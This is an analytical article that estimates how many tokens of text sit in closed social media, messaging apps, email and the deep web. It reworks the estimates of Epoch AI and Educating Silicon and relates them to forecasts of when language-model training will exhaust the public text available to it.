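# Estimates of text beyond the public web: social media, messages, email and the deep web

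## What the estimates count and how they are built

Most text that people write never appears on a page that a search engine can find. It sits in social media feeds that only members can open, in chat histories, in mailboxes and in databases behind a login. Nobody keeps a register of it, so the few estimates that exist derive a total from figures that companies publish, such as the number of users or of messages per day.

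Interest in such totals comes mainly from artificial intelligence. Large language models learn from text, which their developers measure in tokens, the units a model reads. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The biggest training datasets now hold tens of trillions of tokens (T stands for a trillion tokens below). Most of that text comes from the public web, and these datasets have grown much faster than the web has.

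### The exhaustion date

In *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a trend to the datasets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, and found that the datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. They put the growth of text on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, at between 0 and 10 percent a year. The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training dataset would equal the usable stock of public human text if these trends continued, and their median estimate for it was 2028. Epoch AI, in its summary, put the usable stock at about 300T and gave an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032 for the exhaustion date.

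In *Will we run out of ML data?*, published in November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality language data before 2026. Two findings then pushed the forecast back. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Models also turned out to tolerate several passes over the same text, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The forecast seems not to have changed since June 2024. At the end of May 2026, Villalobos and colleagues still listed 300T and the range 2026 to 2032 on their page for the paper.

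The *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a public table of what developers of open-weight models disclose, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 at 15.6T tokens in July 2024, Llama 4 Scout at about 40T in April 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 at 36T a month later. Two models from early 2026 used less than Llama 4 Scout or Qwen 3, with Kimi K2.5 at 30.5T and GLM-5 at 28.5T. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports 30T for the main training phase of Microsoft's own model. The largest disclosed figure is the 45T that Willison (2026) reported for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, but it includes images, audio and video.

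The largest disclosed dataset roughly tripled in two years, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At the old rate of 2.4 a year, it would have reached 90T. A 45T dataset would reach 300T in the autumn of 2028 if growth returned to the old rate, or early in 2030 at the slower rate. Both dates fall within Epoch's interval, so the disclosed figures give no strong reason to reject the forecast, though they suggest a date in the later half of the interval.

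This check is incomplete because several leading developers do not disclose dataset sizes (OpenAI did not for GPT-4, nor Google for Gemini Ultra), and their datasets may be larger. Epoch AI also calculated what would happen if developers "overtrained", that is, trained a smaller model on more text than is optimal for the computing power used, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of 5 moved the exhaustion date to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. The 2025 date looks wrong, because no disclosed dataset came close to 300T that year.

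If public text is running short, text beyond the public web is a natural place to look for more. Whether it would help depends first on how much there is.

### Terms and units

Stocks and flows of text are easy to confuse. A stock is all the text of a given kind stored at one moment, while a flow is the amount people produce in a day or a year. How much of a flow becomes stock depends on retention, which is the share that somebody keeps and the number of years they keep it. A messaging app that deletes everything after a day can have an enormous flow and almost no stock. Training needs stored text, so a daily message count is of little use without an estimate of how much of that text still exists.

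The deep web is the part of the web that search engines do not list, such as pages behind a login or inside a database. A closed platform is a service, like Facebook, that shows most of its content only to people who have logged in. Private text is text written for chosen recipients, mostly messages and email. The borders between these categories are a bit fuzzy. A Facebook post that only the writer's friends can see counts here as closed-platform text, though the writer may well think of it as private. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the "deep web" is narrower than the term suggests, because it is based on a handful of large social platforms and does not count databases separately.

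Most of the raw figures are in words, so an estimator has to convert them to tokens. Villalobos and colleagues measured about 4.4 characters per token on ordinary web pages and 5.5 characters per word, counting the space, which gives 0.8 words per token. The blog Educating Silicon, the source of the other main estimate, uses 0.75. The choice makes little difference, since 100 words come to 125 tokens at the first ratio and 133 at the second. Converting words to tokens means dividing by the ratio, because there are more tokens than words. Multiplying by 0.8 instead gives a figure about a third too low.

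The number of characters per token varies with the kind of text. Using GPT-2's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the Epoch researchers found 4.2 characters per token on web pages but only 3.4 in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The same number of characters therefore yields about 24% more tokens in email. Chinese is written without spaces, so it is unclear what counts as a word, and counting characters is safer. These corrections are small compared with the other uncertainties.

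### Two yardsticks from the public web

Hidden text is usually described as some number of times larger than the public web, so these claims depend on the size of the public web. Villalobos and colleagues give two figures for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training datasets derive, holds about 130T, with a 95 percent interval of 100T to 260T. The indexed web holds about 510T, with a 95 percent interval of 130T to 2,100T.

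The second figure relies on an indirect estimate of the size of Google's index. The researchers chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, then used the number of results Google reported for each to estimate the total number of pages. For example, if one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with an interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page has about 1,750 tokens. Multiplying these central values gives about 440T tokens. The published figure of 510T is a little higher, presumably because the researchers ran a simulation with ranges for the inputs instead of single values.

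Even this count, which covers the most public text, depends on the search tool. Google's programming interface, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

A newer crawl gives some support to Epoch's estimate. Microsoft AI collected about 1.2 trillion pages for its model. Filters for policy, adult content and the like cut that to 794 billion, removing exact copies cut it to 423 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 190 billion. At 1,750 tokens a page, the last two counts correspond to roughly 740T and 330T tokens. A company's crawl differs from Google's index, and its average page may be longer or shorter, but both results are well within Epoch's interval.

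The 510T is also a raw figure, while the 300T behind the exhaustion date is adjusted for quality and repeated use. The Epoch researchers assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, then multiplied that amount to allow for repeated passes. For example, keeping 20 percent and reading it three times turns 510T into 306T. Estimates of messages, email and social media are nearly always raw, so the fair comparison is with 510T. Comparing them with 300T overstates how much private text there is relative to web text.

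### The two main estimates

The first is an appendix to the same Epoch paper. The researchers wanted to know whether there was enough text outside the indexed web to substantially change their forecast, so they needed only enough precision to tell whether the exhaustion date would move by a year or by a decade. They estimated the text on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, added Reddit as a check because its statistics are public, and scaled up from those platforms to the deep web as a whole. They then made shorter calculations for instant messages and email.

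Educating Silicon published the second in May 2024. The post is unsigned, though a footnote cites a paper by the writer. The writer observed that each new generation of language models had needed about ten times more text than the last, and set out to find whether that much text exists. The post tallies nearly every source of text, including web pages, code, books, patents, court records, social media, podcasts, messages and email, and notes where each number came from. It also covers speech, which adds almost nothing to any stock of text because very little of it is recorded.

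The two efforts differ in how much they clean the data. For Twitter, Educating Silicon subtracts a quarter of all tweets as bot-written, while Villalobos and colleagues multiply users by posts per user and subtract nothing. Both rely on company announcements, small academic samples, and industry figures with no clear origin, so any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate measurements would be.

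### The formula and its errors

Underneath, the procedure is nearly the same each time. Count the items people produce per day, remove spam and duplicates, multiply by the average length in words, convert to tokens, and multiply by the retention. As a formula:

**S = 365 × N × u × w × k × Y ÷ r**

S is the stock in tokens, N is the number of items per day, u is the share of items that are neither spam nor duplicates, and w is their mean length in words. The share of the flow that somebody keeps is k, Y is the number of years they keep it, and r is the number of words per token. Some estimates leave out terms, which amounts to making unstated assumptions. Leaving out u, for example, means assuming that no items are spam or duplicates.

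The formula applies today's flow to every past year, so Y should be less than the platform's age if the platform has grown. If it grew steadily from nothing over ten years, its stock equals about five years of the present flow, and Y should be 5.

A hypothetical forum gets 10 million posts a day, half of them spam or copies. At 15 words each, the remaining 5 million posts contain 75 million words, or 100 million tokens at 0.75 words per token. That is 36.5 billion tokens a year. If the company keeps half of the text for four years, the stock is 73 billion tokens, or 0.073T. The indexed web is about 7,000 times larger.

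Suppose each input except the conversion ratio could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. That is not a pessimistic assumption for this kind of data.

| Input | All too high | Central | All too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts per day | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share neither spam nor duplicate | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean length in words | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Share kept | 25% | 50% | 100% |
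| Years kept | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **True stock in tokens** | **2.3 billion** | **73 billion** | **2,300 billion** |

The outer columns show what the true values would be if the central guesses were all wrong in the same direction. Five factors of two multiply to 32, so the true value could be 32 times smaller or larger than the central figure, and the two extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The factor of 32 is the worst case. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The usual rule for combining independent errors in a product (adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root) gives a factor of about 4.7. The forum therefore probably holds between 15 and 340 billion tokens.

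But the errors are not always independent. If the daily count includes one-word comments while the average length comes from a sample of full posts, the result is too high even if each number was measured carefully. A single input can also be off by more than a factor of two. Educating Silicon took the average tweet length from Twitter's data, 33 characters or about 6 words, then sampled tweets from the writer's feed and got an average of 31.6 words. Longer limits on posts may explain part of that gap, and one person's feed is not a random sample, but the choice between the two numbers changes the total for Twitter by a factor of five.

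This is why both papers present their figures as orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues expect their platform estimates to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten. At that precision, the two estimates of Facebook's stock, 100T and 140T, are the same result.

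## Estimating closed social media and the deep web

### Sampling databases

The oldest estimates of the deep web come from samples of databases. The best known is in BrightPlanet's *The Deep Web*, a white paper published in 2000 and updated in 2001. Its author, Michael Bergman, was chairman of a company that sold software for searching databases. He estimated that the deep web was 400 to 550 times the size of the indexed web, then called the surface web. Later studies often reused this ratio instead of measuring again.

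The calculation requires the number of databases and their mean size. BrightPlanet estimated the number by comparing directories of searchable sites. Lycos listed 5,081 and Infomine listed 2,969, with 156 in both. If Infomine's list were a random sample, Lycos would cover 5.3 percent of all sites (156 of 2,969), which implies about 97,000 sites in total. Two other pairs of directories gave estimates of 44,000 and 68,000. BrightPlanet used 100,000 in its calculation.

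To estimate the mean size of a site, it drew sites at random from a list of 17,000 until it had measured 100. That took 700 draws, because most sites gave no way to count their records. The mean was 5.43 million records, and multiplying by 100,000 sites gives 543 billion, or about 550 times the one billion pages then on the surface web. The same calculation in bytes gives 7,440 terabytes, about 400 times the surface web's 18.7 terabytes.

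The updated text multiplies by 200,000 sites, but its totals are still based on 100,000, according to its endnotes. It also gives the mean size of a site as 74.4 megabytes, which must be gigabytes, since 5.43 million records at 13.7 kilobytes each come to 74.4 gigabytes.

The serious problem is that the databases varied so much in size. The mean was 5.43 million records, but the median was 4,950. On BrightPlanet's separate list of the 60 largest sites, two archives, the US National Climatic Data Center and NASA's store of earth observations, held 78 percent of the data, and satellite images and weather readings are not text. The 19 fee-based services on the list, which mainly sold legal, news, business and family records, held about 75 terabytes. That is four times the size of the surface web in 2000, far less than 400 times.

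Lewandowski and Mayr blamed the use of the mean and argued for the median in *Exploring the Academic Invisible Web*. That diagnosis seems wrong, because a total is always the mean times the number of sites, however skewed their sizes are. Multiplying the median by 100,000 sites gives 495 million records for the whole deep web, yet the 60 largest sites alone held about 85 billion.

The estimate went wrong because 100 sites are far too few to determine the mean of such a distribution. Together they held 543 million records, and the largest databases had hundreds of millions each, so one or two sites could account for most of the result. Because each measured site stood for 1,000 others, including or omitting a single site with 300 million records would change the total by 300 billion.

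BrightPlanet chose 100 sites to get a margin of error of 10 percent, but the rule it used applies to percentages in opinion polls. If database sizes follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the size) with this mean and median, the standard error of a mean calculated from 100 sites is over 100 times the mean.

Lewandowski and Mayr guessed that the academic part of the deep web holds 20 to 100 billion documents, including raw data. The lower end comes from a commercial directory of about 13,000 databases, which together hold 18.9 billion records. For the upper end, they took the 85 billion records on the 60 sites that BrightPlanet listed as the largest and assumed that everything else would add little. That is a weak upper limit, because BrightPlanet thought its list might include only 10 to 20 percent of the largest sites. If every document were as long as an average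 web page (about 1,750 tokens), the range would be 35T to 175T tokens. The true figure is probably lower, since many of the records are library catalogue entries or images.

*Accessing the Deep Web* reports an April 2004 survey that used random internet addresses instead of directories. The researchers tried a million addresses, found 190 searchable databases, and scaled this up to an estimate of about 450,000. This suggests that BrightPlanet's count of sites was reasonable for its time and that the weak part of its estimate was the mean site size. About three quarters of the databases held structured records, such as the title and price of a book, instead of prose or other media. Google and Yahoo had each indexed about a third of the sampled records, so part of this "deep" web was also in the indexed web.

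### Epoch's platform estimates

Villalobos and colleagues left out databases. They divided the stock of text on each of the four social platforms by that platform's share of global web traffic, which gave four estimates of the total for the web, and then took the geometric mean of the four (the fourth root of their product).

The table sets their published annual flows beside the flows that follow from the inputs printed in the June 2024 preprint.

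| Platform | Published flow per year | Flow from printed inputs | Published stock | Traffic share | Implied total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 10T | 6.8T | 100T | 3.6% | 3,000T |
| Instagram | 0.8T | 0.3T to 0.6T | 8T | 1.5% | 580T |
| Twitter | 1.5T | 1.0T | 17T | 1.3% | 1,370T |
| Reddit | 0.075T | 0.005T | 0.6T | 0.44% | 140T |
| **Geometric mean** | | | | | **760T** |

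Facebook had 3 billion users, who on average wrote one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. That makes 190 tokens per user per month, or 6.8T tokens a year across all users. The published figure of 10T may just be this total rounded up generously.

For Instagram, the preprint converts 66,000 posts per minute to "about 100 million per year", but that rate gives 95 million a day. "Per year" looks like a slip for "per day", since the published total only makes sense with the daily figure. Even then, at 8 to 16 tokens a post, the yearly flow is somewhat below the published 0.8T tokens. Twitter's 300 million users, at 1.3 posts a day and 7 tokens a post, produce 1.0T tokens a year.

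Reddit has the largest discrepancy. The preprint gives 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day at 21 tokens each. That is about 5 billion tokens a year, while the published flow is 75 billion. Using the lower number would cut Reddit's implied total from 140T to about 9T and roughly halve the final mean, to about 380T.

The printed inputs here are wrong, but the result is about right. The source cited for the daily counts, *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), reported over 500,000 submissions and 5 million comments a day by April 2019, roughly ten times the printed figures. Those counts give 47 billion tokens a year. Reddit was still growing, and 2021 was the busiest year in the 2005 to 2021 comment data used in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), so a flow of 75 billion tokens a year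 is plausible.

The estimate of the stock is also plausible. Baumgartner and colleagues had collected 652 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments up to April 2019, or about 0.15T tokens at the lengths Epoch uses. Five more years at 47 to 75 billion tokens a year would bring the total to between 0.4T and 0.5T, close to the published 0.6T.

Using the lower flows for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and the published flow for Reddit, reduces the geometric mean from 760T to about 510T. The match with Epoch's figure for the indexed web is a coincidence. This one-third reduction is well within the estimate's stated margin of error, and the scaling by traffic is a much bigger concern.

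### Does text follow traffic?

Dividing by traffic share assumes that every site holds text in proportion to its visits. All four platforms should then give the same total, but Facebook gives 3,000T, about 21 times the 140T from Reddit.

YouTube is another test. It receives about 7 percent of traffic, so it should hold about 53T if the web holds 760T. Educating Silicon put the useful speech in all of YouTube's public videos at 7T. Comments would have to contain several times as much text as the speech to close the gap. The traffic shares may also be off. They come from a ranking of websites, which presumably misses much of the time people spend in phone apps. If a platform's share is too low, the implied total is too high.

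The estimate also depends on the choice of average. The geometric mean of the four totals is 760T and the ordinary mean is about 1,270T. Adding up the four stocks and dividing by their combined traffic share of 6.8 percent gives about 1,840T. This last method is arguably the natural one for estimating a total, because a few very large sites hold much of the text and the geometric mean gives them less weight. The mean was right for databases for the same reason. But the result then depends almost entirely on Facebook, and a platform where people write all day is not typical of the web. The data are not enough to determine which average is best.

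Another problem is that the four platforms' shares are shares of all web traffic, so dividing by them gives the text on the whole web, including the indexed part. Villalobos and colleagues describe the calculation that way in the text but label the result as the deep web in their table. Adding 760T to the 510T of the indexed web therefore counts the indexed web twice. By this method, the deep web would be the difference, 250T. The method is too coarse for this subtraction, though. With the reworked mean, the deep web would be zero, which can't be right, since Facebook alone holds tens of trillions of tokens.

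### The 3,100T "whole web" figure

The same paper has a separate and larger figure for the whole web, 3,100T. It starts from an estimate that people uploaded between 180T and 500T in 2024, then works backwards by assuming that the average internet user has always produced the same amount. As a formula:

**S = D × Σ U(y) ÷ U(2024)**

D is the amount uploaded in 2024, and U(y) is the number of internet users in year y, calculated as the world population times the share of people online. That share follows an S-shaped curve that reaches one half in 2016. The sum runs over all years from 1950 on. The total uploaded over the internet's history then equals between 11 and 12 years of uploads at the 2024 rate. A range of 180T to 500T a year therefore gives a total of roughly 2,100T to 5,800T, and a total of 3,100T corresponds to about 270T a year.

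This estimate is larger than the other figures, 760T and 510T, which add up to only 1,270T even with double-counting. Most of the difference comes from the annual flow. Scaling the published platform flows by traffic share and taking the geometric mean gives about 75T a year, compared with 270T in this estimate. The number of years explains very little of the difference, because the platform estimates also use about ten.

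The 2022 version of the paper had a similar gap between estimates. A model based on popular platforms gave 441 trillion words, and one based on internet users gave 2,010 trillion. The researchers seem to have counted the internet-user model among those they trusted least.

Deletion may explain some of the rest. The formula counts everything people ever uploaded, including text since deleted, while the 510T covers only pages that still exist. The paper cites studies that found that 2 to 16 percent of web links break each year. If the text behind them disappeared at the same rate, 3,100T would shrink to between 1,100T and 2,600T. This overstates the loss, since some pages only move to a new address. Still, 3,100T is better read as an estimate of everything ever posted than of what anyone could collect.

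This figure is close to a separate total in the paper, "3 quadrillion tokens", only by chance. That total adds about 1,000T each for content platforms, messaging apps and a high estimate of the indexed web.

### Comparison with Educating Silicon

There have been two independent attempts at direct platform counts, which need no scaling by traffic. The second column below uses the printed inputs, except for Reddit, where it uses Pushshift's counts.

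| Platform | Villalobos and colleagues | Reworked | Educating Silicon | Main difference in inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100T | 68T | 140T | Number and length of posts; comments |
| Weibo | not counted | n/a | 38T | n/a |
| Twitter | 17T | 12T | 11T | Years counted; removal of bots |
| Instagram | 8T | 3T to 6T | not counted | n/a |
| Reddit | 0.6T | 0.4T to 0.5T | not counted | n/a |

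The Facebook estimates are similar mostly by luck, because their inputs differ widely. Educating Silicon started from a company statement that Facebook had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, calculated that this meant 0.9 posts per user per day, and extended the rate to 2024 to get 6 trillion posts of 17.5 words, or 23 tokens, each. Epoch's inputs imply only 0.36 trillion posts in ten years, 17 times fewer, but each post is 2.6 times longer, and 1.8 trillion comments supply two thirds of the text. Multiplying Epoch's number of posts by Educating Silicon's post length gives 8T tokens, and multiplying Educating Silicon's number of posts by Epoch's post length gives 360T.

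Both estimates also account incorrectly for growth in users. Facebook had about 1.5 billion users in 2015 and 3 billion in 2024, so the average was probably around 2.25 billion. Villalobos and colleagues used 3 billion for the whole decade, and Educating Silicon used 1.5 billion. Using 2.25 billion instead lowers the reworked Epoch figure to about 51T and raises the other to about 210T, which widens the gap from a factor of two to a factor of four.

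Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the posting rate, which is one post a month in one estimate and 27 in the other. The rate of 27 is probably too high for recent years. Educating Silicon notes that public posting has slowed and that the true number of posts may be anywhere between 2 and 6 trillion. The rate of one may be too low, because if it describes a typical user rather than the mean, it misses the minority who write most of the posts. On TikTok, for example, a quarter of users post 98 percent of the videos.

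Mark Zuckerberg reportedly said that Meta's user data is a larger corpus than all of Common Crawl, which holds about 130T. That would fit the higher figures, but the remark doesn't separate text from pictures and video.

Estimates for Twitter are better supported because outsiders have measured the platform directly. Good Authority's *Twitter users mostly retweet politicians and celebrities. That's a big change* puts original text on Twitter at 20.5 gigabytes a day in 2013 and about half that some years later. At 4 bytes per token, this is between 1T and 1.9T tokens a year. Twelve years at those rates would produce 11T to 22T tokens, a range that includes both published figures.

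The Twitter estimates contain two errors that cancel out. Neither estimate removes retweets, which made up half of all tweets according to GDELT Project's *Visualizing Eight Years Of Twitter's Evolution*, and both seem to assume that tweets are shorter than they are. The GDELT Project counted about 320 million tweets a day at the end of 2018. If the lower figure of 10.5 gigabytes dates from around then, each original tweet had about 66 bytes, or 16 tokens, while the estimates use 7 or 8.

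Tweets in the feed of Educating Silicon's writer averaged 31.6 words. Longer limits on posts are a poor explanation for this figure, because the GDELT Project's *Visualizing A Decade Of Twitter's Evolution* found that the average size of original tweets stayed roughly stable from 2012 to 2022.

Educating Silicon estimates Weibo's text by scaling its Twitter estimate. Users of the two services post at similar rates, but the average Weibo post has 55 Chinese characters, which Educating Silicon counts as 38 words, compared with 6 words for a tweet. It then converts words to tokens with a ratio meant for English. The Weibo estimate of 38T tokens is therefore less certain than the Twitter estimate of 11T, though it seems likely that Weibo holds more text.

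Together, Facebook, Weibo, Twitter and Instagram hold between 100T and 270T, or a fifth to a half of the indexed web. Facebook accounts for most of the total and most of the uncertainty. Platforms that neither source counted, such as LinkedIn and the Russian network VK, would add to this, but they would have to hold several times as much as these four for the total to reach even 1,000T.

Many of the inputs are old. Facebook's post count dates from 2015, and Educating Silicon's figures for Twitter date from 2014 (tweets per day) and 2018 (tweet length). GDELT Project's *How Big Is Twitter?* shows that Twitter's volume fell from a peak of nearly 500 million tweets a day in July 2013 until 2019, then returned to that level early in the pandemic. Still, bringing the estimates forward from mid-2024 to the end of 2026 changes the total much less than choosing a different posting rate for Facebook.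 At Epoch's published flows, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter together add about 12T a year, or about 30T over that period.

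## Estimating instant messages and email

People write far more in private messages than in public posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that users of messaging apps write 165T a year, more than 16 times their figure for Facebook. Most text outside the public web is therefore probably in chat histories and mailboxes. The amount stored there depends mainly on how long people keep their messages, and estimates of it depend on how many copies of each text are counted.

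### Two estimates of stored messages

Villalobos and colleagues start from 100 billion messages a day. At 4.5 tokens each, that is about 165T tokens a year. They estimate the stock at over 1,000T tokens. They give no retention period, but 1,000T is about six years of messages at that rate.

The figure of 4.5 tokens per message is a mistake. The average message in their source has 5.66 words, and they multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, so the flow is about 260T tokens a year, and six years of it would be about 1,550T. They convert in the right direction in their email estimate, which is in the same appendix.

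Educating Silicon covers more apps, with 140 billion messages a day for Meta's apps, 45 billion for WeChat, 8 billion for Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion for Snapchat. The writer leaves out SMS, at perhaps 23 billion a day, as mostly automated, and rounds the total to 200 billion. It is unclear whether these figures count messages sent or received, so a message to a group with nine other members could count once or nine times. If the Meta figure counted messages sent, each user would send 40 a day. The writer thought that was too many, and so took the total as messages received and halved it.

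That leaves 100 billion messages a day at 5.85 words each, or about 285T a year. The writer guesses that companies store 75 percent of this and that about three years of history exist, which gives 650T.

Both calculations use 100 billion messages of nearly the same length, and their annual flows are almost equal once the conversion error is corrected. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from retention. One estimate counts three quarters of three years of messages, or 2.25 years of flow, while the other counts six years. Correcting the conversion widens the gap between the estimates from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2.4, because the error had partly offset the difference in retention.

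A stock of six years of messages is possible but seems high. According to veb.it's *WhatsApp, quanti messaggi si inviano ogni giorno* (2026), WhatsApp carried about 30 billion messages a day in 2015, 65 billion in 2018 and 100 billion in 2020, and industry estimates for 2024 and 2025 are 140 to 150 billion. If traffic grew steadily between those dates, all WhatsApp messages sent from 2015 to mid-2024 equal about eight years of traffic at 100 billion a day. Three quarters of them would have to survive to make up six years.

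Data from phones suggest a shorter period. For *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content*, Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues (2018) copied the message records of 111 students, without the text, and found about 15 months of history on the average phone. Some students had started using the app recently, and some had deleted old messages. Backups may go back further, so 15 months is probably too low.

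### How many messages, and how long

The 100 billion in Epoch's estimate comes from *Say 👋 to Messenger*, where Mosseri and Chudnovsky (2020) wrote that people "send" more than 100 billion messages a day across all of Facebook's apps. Soon afterwards, NDTV reported Mark Zuckerberg as saying that WhatsApp alone "delivers" close to 100 billion a day. Taken literally, the first figure counts messages and the second counts delivered copies, but the company may well use "send" and "deliver" interchangeably.

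The students in the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues sent 38 messages a day and received 107, so 40 sent messages a day is not absurd, at least for young people who use the app heavily. If their ratio held everywhere, there would be 36 percent as many distinct messages as received ones, somewhat below the half that Educating Silicon assumed. The reported 200 billion messages a day could then mean anywhere from 72 billion to 200 billion distinct messages, depending on what the companies count.

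Newer figures don't settle this. WhatsApp's last official daily count dates from October 2020. Meta (2026) announced a record of 30 million WhatsApp messages per second, but that was a momentary peak, so it can't be converted into a daily total. It is 17 times the average rate at 150 billion messages a day, which is 1.7 million per second. That gap is large, so daily traffic may have grown past 150 billion.

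AI systems send a very small share of these messages so far. *WhatsApp Is Becoming a Contact Center* (Fisher, 2026) reported that people had just over 10 million conversations a week with business AIs on WhatsApp and Messenger. Even at 100 messages per conversation, that would equal about 0.1 percent of WhatsApp's traffic. Ordinary automated notices, such as delivery updates, may be a larger share.

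Message length is less certain than the similar figures of 5.66 and 5.85 words suggest. The 5.66 figure averages the 111 students' individual averages, so students who rarely write count as much as those who write all day. The researchers recruited mainly on campus in Israel, and the students presumably wrote mostly in Hebrew. Hebrew attaches articles and many prepositions to the next word, so the same messages would have more words in English.

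Other samples have longer messages. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) found an average of 11.4 words per message on a dating app. In *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), which covers public WhatsApp groups used by Venezuelan refugees, a quarter of messages had three words or fewer, but 5.1 percent had over 100 and 1.1 percent had over 500. Those shares imply a mean of at least 15 words, though many of the longest messages were presumably forwarded copies. If the true average is closer to 11 words than 6, both message estimates are too low by about half.

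Neither estimate includes voice notes. The Outlier (2024) put them at 7 billion a day on WhatsApp. If they last 30 seconds on average and people speak at 140 words per minute, the rate Educating Silicon uses, they contain about 490 billion words a day, almost as many as 100 billion typed messages contain.

### Two estimates of email

Villalobos and colleagues start from more than 300 billion emails received a day, or roughly 100 trillion a year. They assume that 10 percent are unique and that each of these has 50 words. That gives 500 trillion words, or 625 trillion tokens, which they describe as the same order of magnitude as the text on the deep web.

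This compares one year of email (625T) with their deep web figure, which covers everything in storage. If people keep email for five years, the stored total is about 3,100T, or six times the indexed web.

Educating Silicon starts from 350 billion emails a day and removes 85 percent as spam, the top of a 50 to 85 percent range. It then removes three quarters of the rest, on the assumption that the total counts an email once for each recipient. That leaves 11 billion a day, or about two per internet user. At 50 words each, five years of stored emails come to 1,200T. The post puts about 400T of this in Gmail without showing a calculation.

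This estimate also contains a small error. Removing 85 percent of 350 billion leaves 52 billion, but the post gives 45 billion, which would be correct for a total of 300 billion. Correcting the error and removing some later rounding gives about 1,600T.

Both estimates assume five years of retention and differ mainly in the share of emails they count as unique, which is 10 percent in one and about 3 percent in the other. Current volumes help a little in choosing between them. Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) gives 361.6 billion emails a day in 2024 and forecasts 392.5 billion a day for 2026. Hostinger's *How many emails are sent per day?* gives 4.55 billion email users in 2025. At the 2025 user count, 10 percent of the 2026 volume would be almost nine unique emails per user per day, which is a lot, given that many people have an account mainly to sign up for other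 services. Three percent would be between two and three.

The answer also depends on what "unique" means. Receipts and password notices differ from one another by a name or a number, so software that removes exact copies would keep them. Ten percent may be reasonable for distinct emails, and 3 percent seems closer for emails that a person wrote. Hostinger estimates that over 160 billion spam emails are sent a day in 2026, about 41 percent of the total. Newsletters and automated notices add to that, but there seems to be no good measurement of their share.

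The figure of 50 words per email is also doubtful. Educating Silicon found it consistent with a personal inbox and with the Enron emails, but Villalobos and colleagues measured 1,010 Enron emails and found an average of 1,618 characters, or about 290 words. A few very long emails may raise that average, and quoted replies probably account for part of it. Quoted text is another form of duplication, because each reply stores the earlier messages again.

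### The effect of retention and duplication

The table varies only the distinct share and the years of retention. It assumes 200 billion messages a day at 5.7 words each, 392.5 billion emails a day at 50 words each, and 0.75 words per token.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages: distinct share | 36% | 50% | 100% |
| Messages: years kept | 1.25 | 2.25 | 6 |
| **Stock of messages** | **250T** | **620T** | **3,300T** |
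| Emails: distinct share | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Emails: years kept | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| **Stock of email** | **570T** | **2,400T** | **9,600T** |

The low case for messages uses the students' ratio of sent to received messages and their 15 months of history. The middle case follows Educating Silicon. The high case treats all 200 billion as separate messages and keeps them for the six years that Epoch's figures imply. For email, the low and high shares are close to those in the two published estimates, and the periods are guesses.

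These two inputs alone make the high estimate 13 times the low one for messages and 17 times for email. A more recent email count changes little, since Radicati's volume for 2026 is only 9 percent above its figure for 2024. The high estimates for messages and email add up to about 25 times the indexed web.

### The Berkeley study

An early count from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a much higher ratio. *How Much Information?* (Lyman and Varian, 2003) estimated that email generated about 400,000 terabytes of new information a year and instant messages 274 terabytes. It put the surface web at about 170 terabytes, so a year of email would be over 2,000 times as large.

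The email figure comes from multiplying 31 billion emails a day by 59 kilobytes each, which gives about 668,000 terabytes a year. Subtracting spam and other bulk mail leaves between 334,000 and 441,000 terabytes.

Very little of the average email's 59 kilobytes can be text. By the study's scale, a typewritten page takes 2 kilobytes, so an email of that size would be about 30 pages long if it were all text. A 50-word email has about 275 characters, less than half a percent of 59 kilobytes. Attached files and formatting code must account for most of the bytes, though Lyman and Varian don't mention attachments in their discussion of email. Their estimate for instant messages covers only text, at 150 bytes per message.

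The ratio is much smaller when only text is compared. People received about 7.5 trillion emails in 2002, not counting the third removed as spam. At 275 bytes each, these contained about 2,100 terabytes of text, or 12 times the surface web. But the web figure includes images and other files. If text made up 40 percent of it, the ratio would be about 30. Even that is too high for distinct text, because it counts every recipient's copy. It also again compares a full year of email with the web at a single point in time.

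The first edition of *How Much Information?*, from 2000, estimated the yearly flow of email at 11,285 to 20,350 terabytes, but the amount stored in all the world's mailboxes at just over 900 terabytes. Only about one message in 17 was kept, so mailboxes held roughly three weeks of mail. Five years of stored mail is a reasonable guess today only because storage has become so much cheaper.

### Text typed to AI assistants

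Neither of the two main estimates counts what people type to AI assistants. The same formula can be used to estimate it, but most of the inputs below are assumptions because the starting figure is for what an assistant writes rather than what people type. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day.

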